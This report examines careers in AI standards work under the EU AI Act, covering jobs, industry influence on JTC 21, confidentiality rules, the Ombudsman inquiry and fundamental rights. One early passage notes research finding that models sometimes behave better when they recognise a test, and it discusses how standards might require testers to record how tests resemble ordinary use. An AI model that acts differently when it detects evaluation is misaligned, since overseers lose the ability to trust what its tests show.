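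The 2026 amendments create more standards work, but in a different area. Legislators want the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and older product safety laws. These could help a medical device maker avoid duplicate tests and paperwork. Someone who wants to influence the most capable models would do better to work on the code of practice, or on the research that a future request for model standards would need.

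## Who recommends and hires for standards work, and how far industry controls it

Since 2023 a few organisations, including some small non-profits and one leading AI developer, have hired people to bring AI safety research into standards committees. Career advisers say little about these jobs, and campaigners argue that large companies already control the committees.

### The jobs

The AI Standards Lab began in March 2023 as a pilot led by Koen Holtman in the AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out safety research projects. Its staff review the safety literature, rewrite the useful parts in the language of standards using an internal style guide, and offer the result to a committee. For JTC 21 they planned checklists of risk sources, the harms that could follow and measures to manage them.

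A paper might report that models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test. A standards writer would have to turn that finding into a requirement a company can meet and an auditor can check, such as recording how testers made the test resemble ordinary use.

It makes sense to arrive with finished text. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent a long time in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can therefore frame the draft, he said in the group's investigation *Bias baked in*. A safety group with a good draft could do the same.

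The Lab wanted two or three full-time research analysts to start in early 2024, though it was still raising the money to expand. The contracts were for eight to 12 months at $25 to $35 an hour, or roughly $52,000 to $73,000 for a full year of 40-hour weeks, and applicants did not have to live in the EU. Another advert, on the job site Jobijoba, offered the same rate for 12 months. By March 2026 the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board was listing the Lab as a remote, self-organised volunteer opportunity. The Lab may still have paid staff, but people looking for a salary probably shouldn't count on finding one there.

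In 2026 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, offered a job closer to a conventional one. According to *Standards Researcher*, a listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board with an AI-written summary, the researcher would draft and revise standards on risk management and the evaluation of language models. They would work across ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and NIST, sit on committees and make two to six trips a year. SaferAI preferred people in Paris or London.

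Google DeepMind has advertised two posts that include standards work. *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026) required ten years' experience in public policy, communications or government affairs, including three on AI governance, AI safety or emerging technology. *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind* required seven years' experience in policy, national security or the AI industry. Both managers would deal with ISO, INCITS and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and put new standards into practice inside the company. They would also oversee arrangements for governments to test DeepMind's models.

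NIST has sponsored a more junior post through the University of Maryland. The person hired finds committees NIST should contribute to, drafts the contributions and attends the meetings, sometimes as an editor.

| Employer | Post | How much of the job is standards work | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Standards Lab | Research analyst | All | $25–35 an hour |
| SaferAI | Standards researcher | All | "Competitive", with no figure |
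| University of Maryland, for NIST | Standards post | All | From $60,000 |
| Google DeepMind | Governance manager | Part | $188,000–205,000 in the US, plus a 15% target bonus |
| Google DeepMind | Senior manager | Part | $228,000–248,000 in the US, plus a 20% target bonus |

The DeepMind posts are a change from 2019, when Cihon found the leading labs largely absent from the committees. DeepMind's managers help set its positions on regulation and on what outside auditors may see, so they may have to argue for less oversight than they would personally choose. The non-profit jobs mostly avoid this conflict. However, DeepMind's managers can also find out which safety practices a leading developer actually follows, which an outsider would struggle to do.

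### What career advisers say

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, recommends technical governance as a path. Its *Technical governance* gives information security standards for advanced models as an example of policy that needs technical experts, and names NIST as an employer. It doesn't mention ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC committees. The site's menu lists no career review of standards work.

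Its general advice still applies. It says many roles need people who can explain technical ideas to non-experts more than they need leading researchers, which fits committee work. It also warns that pay is lower than in industry and that jobs depending on short contracts or government funding are less secure. The Lab's contracts had both drawbacks.

The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board is more encouraging. It tagged both SaferAI's post and the *Senior Standards and Governance Manager* listing as routes to "direct high impact on an important cause". But a tag on a job board is weak evidence, because it comes with no estimate of what the work achieves.

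### Evidence of influence on drafts

There appears to be no published case of the AI Standards Lab, SaferAI or a similar safety group changing a particular clause in a standard. They may have done so, but committee papers are confidential, so an applicant can't check.

The closest documented case is the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that the Commission later found insufficient for the AI Act. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it, while others objected that it did not fit the Act. The two sides eventually agreed to start a new project and go through the text line by line, keeping the international wording where it fitted and changing the rest.

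The same expert described a related argument about the ISO/IEC definition of risk, which could have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. Nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until people saw it in JTC 21, where the text had to support a law. That suggests an expert with a safety concern is more likely to win if they can point to a legal requirement the draft fails to meet.

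It is hard to say who deserves the credit, because the account comes from one anonymous participant and the Commission had its own objections to ISO/IEC 42001. The argument also held up work on quality management for more than a year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Some of its interviewees suspected companies of stalling to keep the work at the international level, but they offered no proof.

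### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so in January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published its own count of 143 people. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21" and added people whom other posts or conference profiles clearly described as taking part.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
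| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one person there. A few multinationals had more, with four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry still had the majority and put the number of registered experts at more than 200. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group sent out in March 2025. CEN-CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform, so outsiders can't see how many people answered or how the group classified them.

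The two counts may differ because a self-employed consultant could choose the label "independents" in a questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory would probably count the same person under consultancies. The methods also favour different people, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, and a questionnaire about inclusiveness may attract more answers from people who care about it.

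The people missing from the first count could also explain the gap. If JTC 21 had 200 experts, including all 143 people counted, the researchers missed 57. If fewer than 22 of those 57 came from companies and consultancies, these groups would make up less than half of the committee. So the Commission's later claim is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it without the full results.

Neither count measures influence, because someone who drafts every week counts the same as someone who never speaks. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people really follow the work and at most five write the standards.

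Company staff had shaped some of the wording of JTC 21's standards before the committee began to discuss it. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were very similar to ISO/IEC ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of the editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. Seven is a small sample, though, and editors have to follow their group's instructions.

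The European Commission points out that Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This is good evidence that the largest companies don't have complete control, because a convenor judges when the group has reached consensus. It is weaker evidence about the balance between business and the public, since small firms also have to pay for compliance.

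The Commission also argues that standards need industry expertise and that companies are their main users. That is reasonable, because a committee without people who build AI systems could easily require a test that nobody can carry out. But neither point explains why one company should need several seats.

### One company in several delegations

A company with branches in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each, as Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory. For example, a firm with offices in Dublin, Paris and Berlin can put an employee on each country's mirror committee, and all three can then seek nomination to the same JTC 21 working group.

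In that group, they appear to represent three countries. Meetings identify people by name and country, and the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Consultants don't have to say publicly who is paying them. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make nearly the same point, and said they later found out that all of these people had the same line manager. A convenor who doesn't know that the speakers share an employer could easily mistake one company's view for broad agreement.

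At a formal vote the firm has to persuade each country's mirror committee, which is harder, but companies have a strong presence there too. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the British, French and Dutch committees. Civil society had two of the 89 members in Britain and 4 per cent of the members in France. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the position agreed by the national committee.

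But a single newcomer from a non-profit would have increased civil society's membership of the British committee by half. And if only a handful of people do the drafting, someone who reads every document and comes to meetings with replacement text could have influence far beyond their one seat in 89.

People who moved from standards work to the Code of Practice for general-purpose models would still find companies involved. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory, model developers had workshops with the chairs that other groups could not attend.

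### Confidentiality and the Ombudsman's decision

The confidentiality rules affect what a participant can tell an employer, a funder or the public. The European Commission set out three of them for the Ombudsman:

- Participants should not share working documents outside the bodies involved in the work.
- If they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, they may not reveal who else was there, or whom those people represent, without consent.
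- They assign the rights to exploit their contributions to CEN-CENELEC. They may still reuse their own text if that does not harm the exploitation of the shared document.

People can say that they belong to a committee, and many do on LinkedIn, but it is hard for them to prove what they achieved there. An expert who turns a "should" into a "shall" can't simply publish the two drafts and the comment that led to the change. This makes it harder for the expert to win the next grant or job, and for anyone else to judge whether the work is worth funding. Someone who plans to spend several years on a committee should probably also publish research under their own name.

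Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, quotes a participant from a non-profit who waited nine months for access to documents. Its complaint in July 2025 led to the European Ombudsman's inquiry. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

The European Commission replied that it did not hold information on affiliations and that releasing preparatory papers would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It also rejected using the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning experts with an interest, but it does not justify secrecy, since experts could declare their employers and clients and still take part.

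In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in a letter that important questions about transparency remained. She noted that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

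The Ombudsman's decision concerns the Commission's conduct and doesn't settle whether industry dominates JTC 21. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, so their confidentiality rules will probably stay in place unless they choose to relax them or legislators intervene.

### Funding for consumer groups and unions

EU law gives four kinds of interest a right to representation in European standards work: small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. One organisation represents each of them and receives EU money, but none has a vote. The European Commission gave these average yearly grants:

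| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average yearly grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The grants cover standards of every kind, so only part of the money goes to AI. ANEC nonetheless has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors the work. ETUC reported that it, ANEC and Small Business Standards attended the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, along with several non-profits. About 200 people had registered.

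Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering members' feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. Organisations like ETUC may therefore be worth considering as employers, especially for someone who cares about workers or consumers as well as advanced AI.

A safety non-profit has no comparable guaranteed income. It can look for other EU support, such as StandICT.eu, which funds experts who need help to take part. The Commission acknowledges that even the four funded organisations struggle with the cost and length of the work and find it hard to contribute to international standards. A group with one or two staff would probably do better to follow one committee, SC 42 or JTC 21, than both.

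### Standards and fundamental rights

Even a balanced committee might be the wrong place to decide some questions. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire, which engineers can measure. But engineers have no special authority to decide how much discrimination is acceptable.

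BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) therefore asked legislators to stop using standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values. Shrishak worries, more practically, that a company could complete every step a standard lists for finding and reducing bias in a dataset and still sell a system that discriminates.

In its 2025 response, the European Commission acknowledged that bringing fundamental rights into product safety law might be a new challenge. It said it had asked CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights, and that far more such experts were taking part than in work for other product safety laws. These experts include people from Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, a children's rights organisation. The Commission also pointed to the review and objection procedures that apply to every harmonised standard.

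These safeguards could catch a standard that plainly contradicts the law. They are less useful where the law is vague, as it is on how much risk is acceptable, because a reviewer has little to compare the standard with. More rights experts on the committee would improve the discussion, but nobody elected them to make the decision either.

If standards left out discrimination altogether, most providers of high-risk systems would decide for themselves how to look for it and what to write down, because they assess their own compliance. Giorgi objects to handing decisions about rights to private organisations, but lists questions that a standard could usefully answer, such as who receives the data when a system seems to discriminate, whether there is a report, and who reads it.

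A committee could require the provider of a hiring system to compare rejection rates between groups, publish the method and keep the results. Legislators and courts would still decide how large a difference the law allows. An expert in JTC 21 can push for these requirements without claiming authority to set the legal limit.
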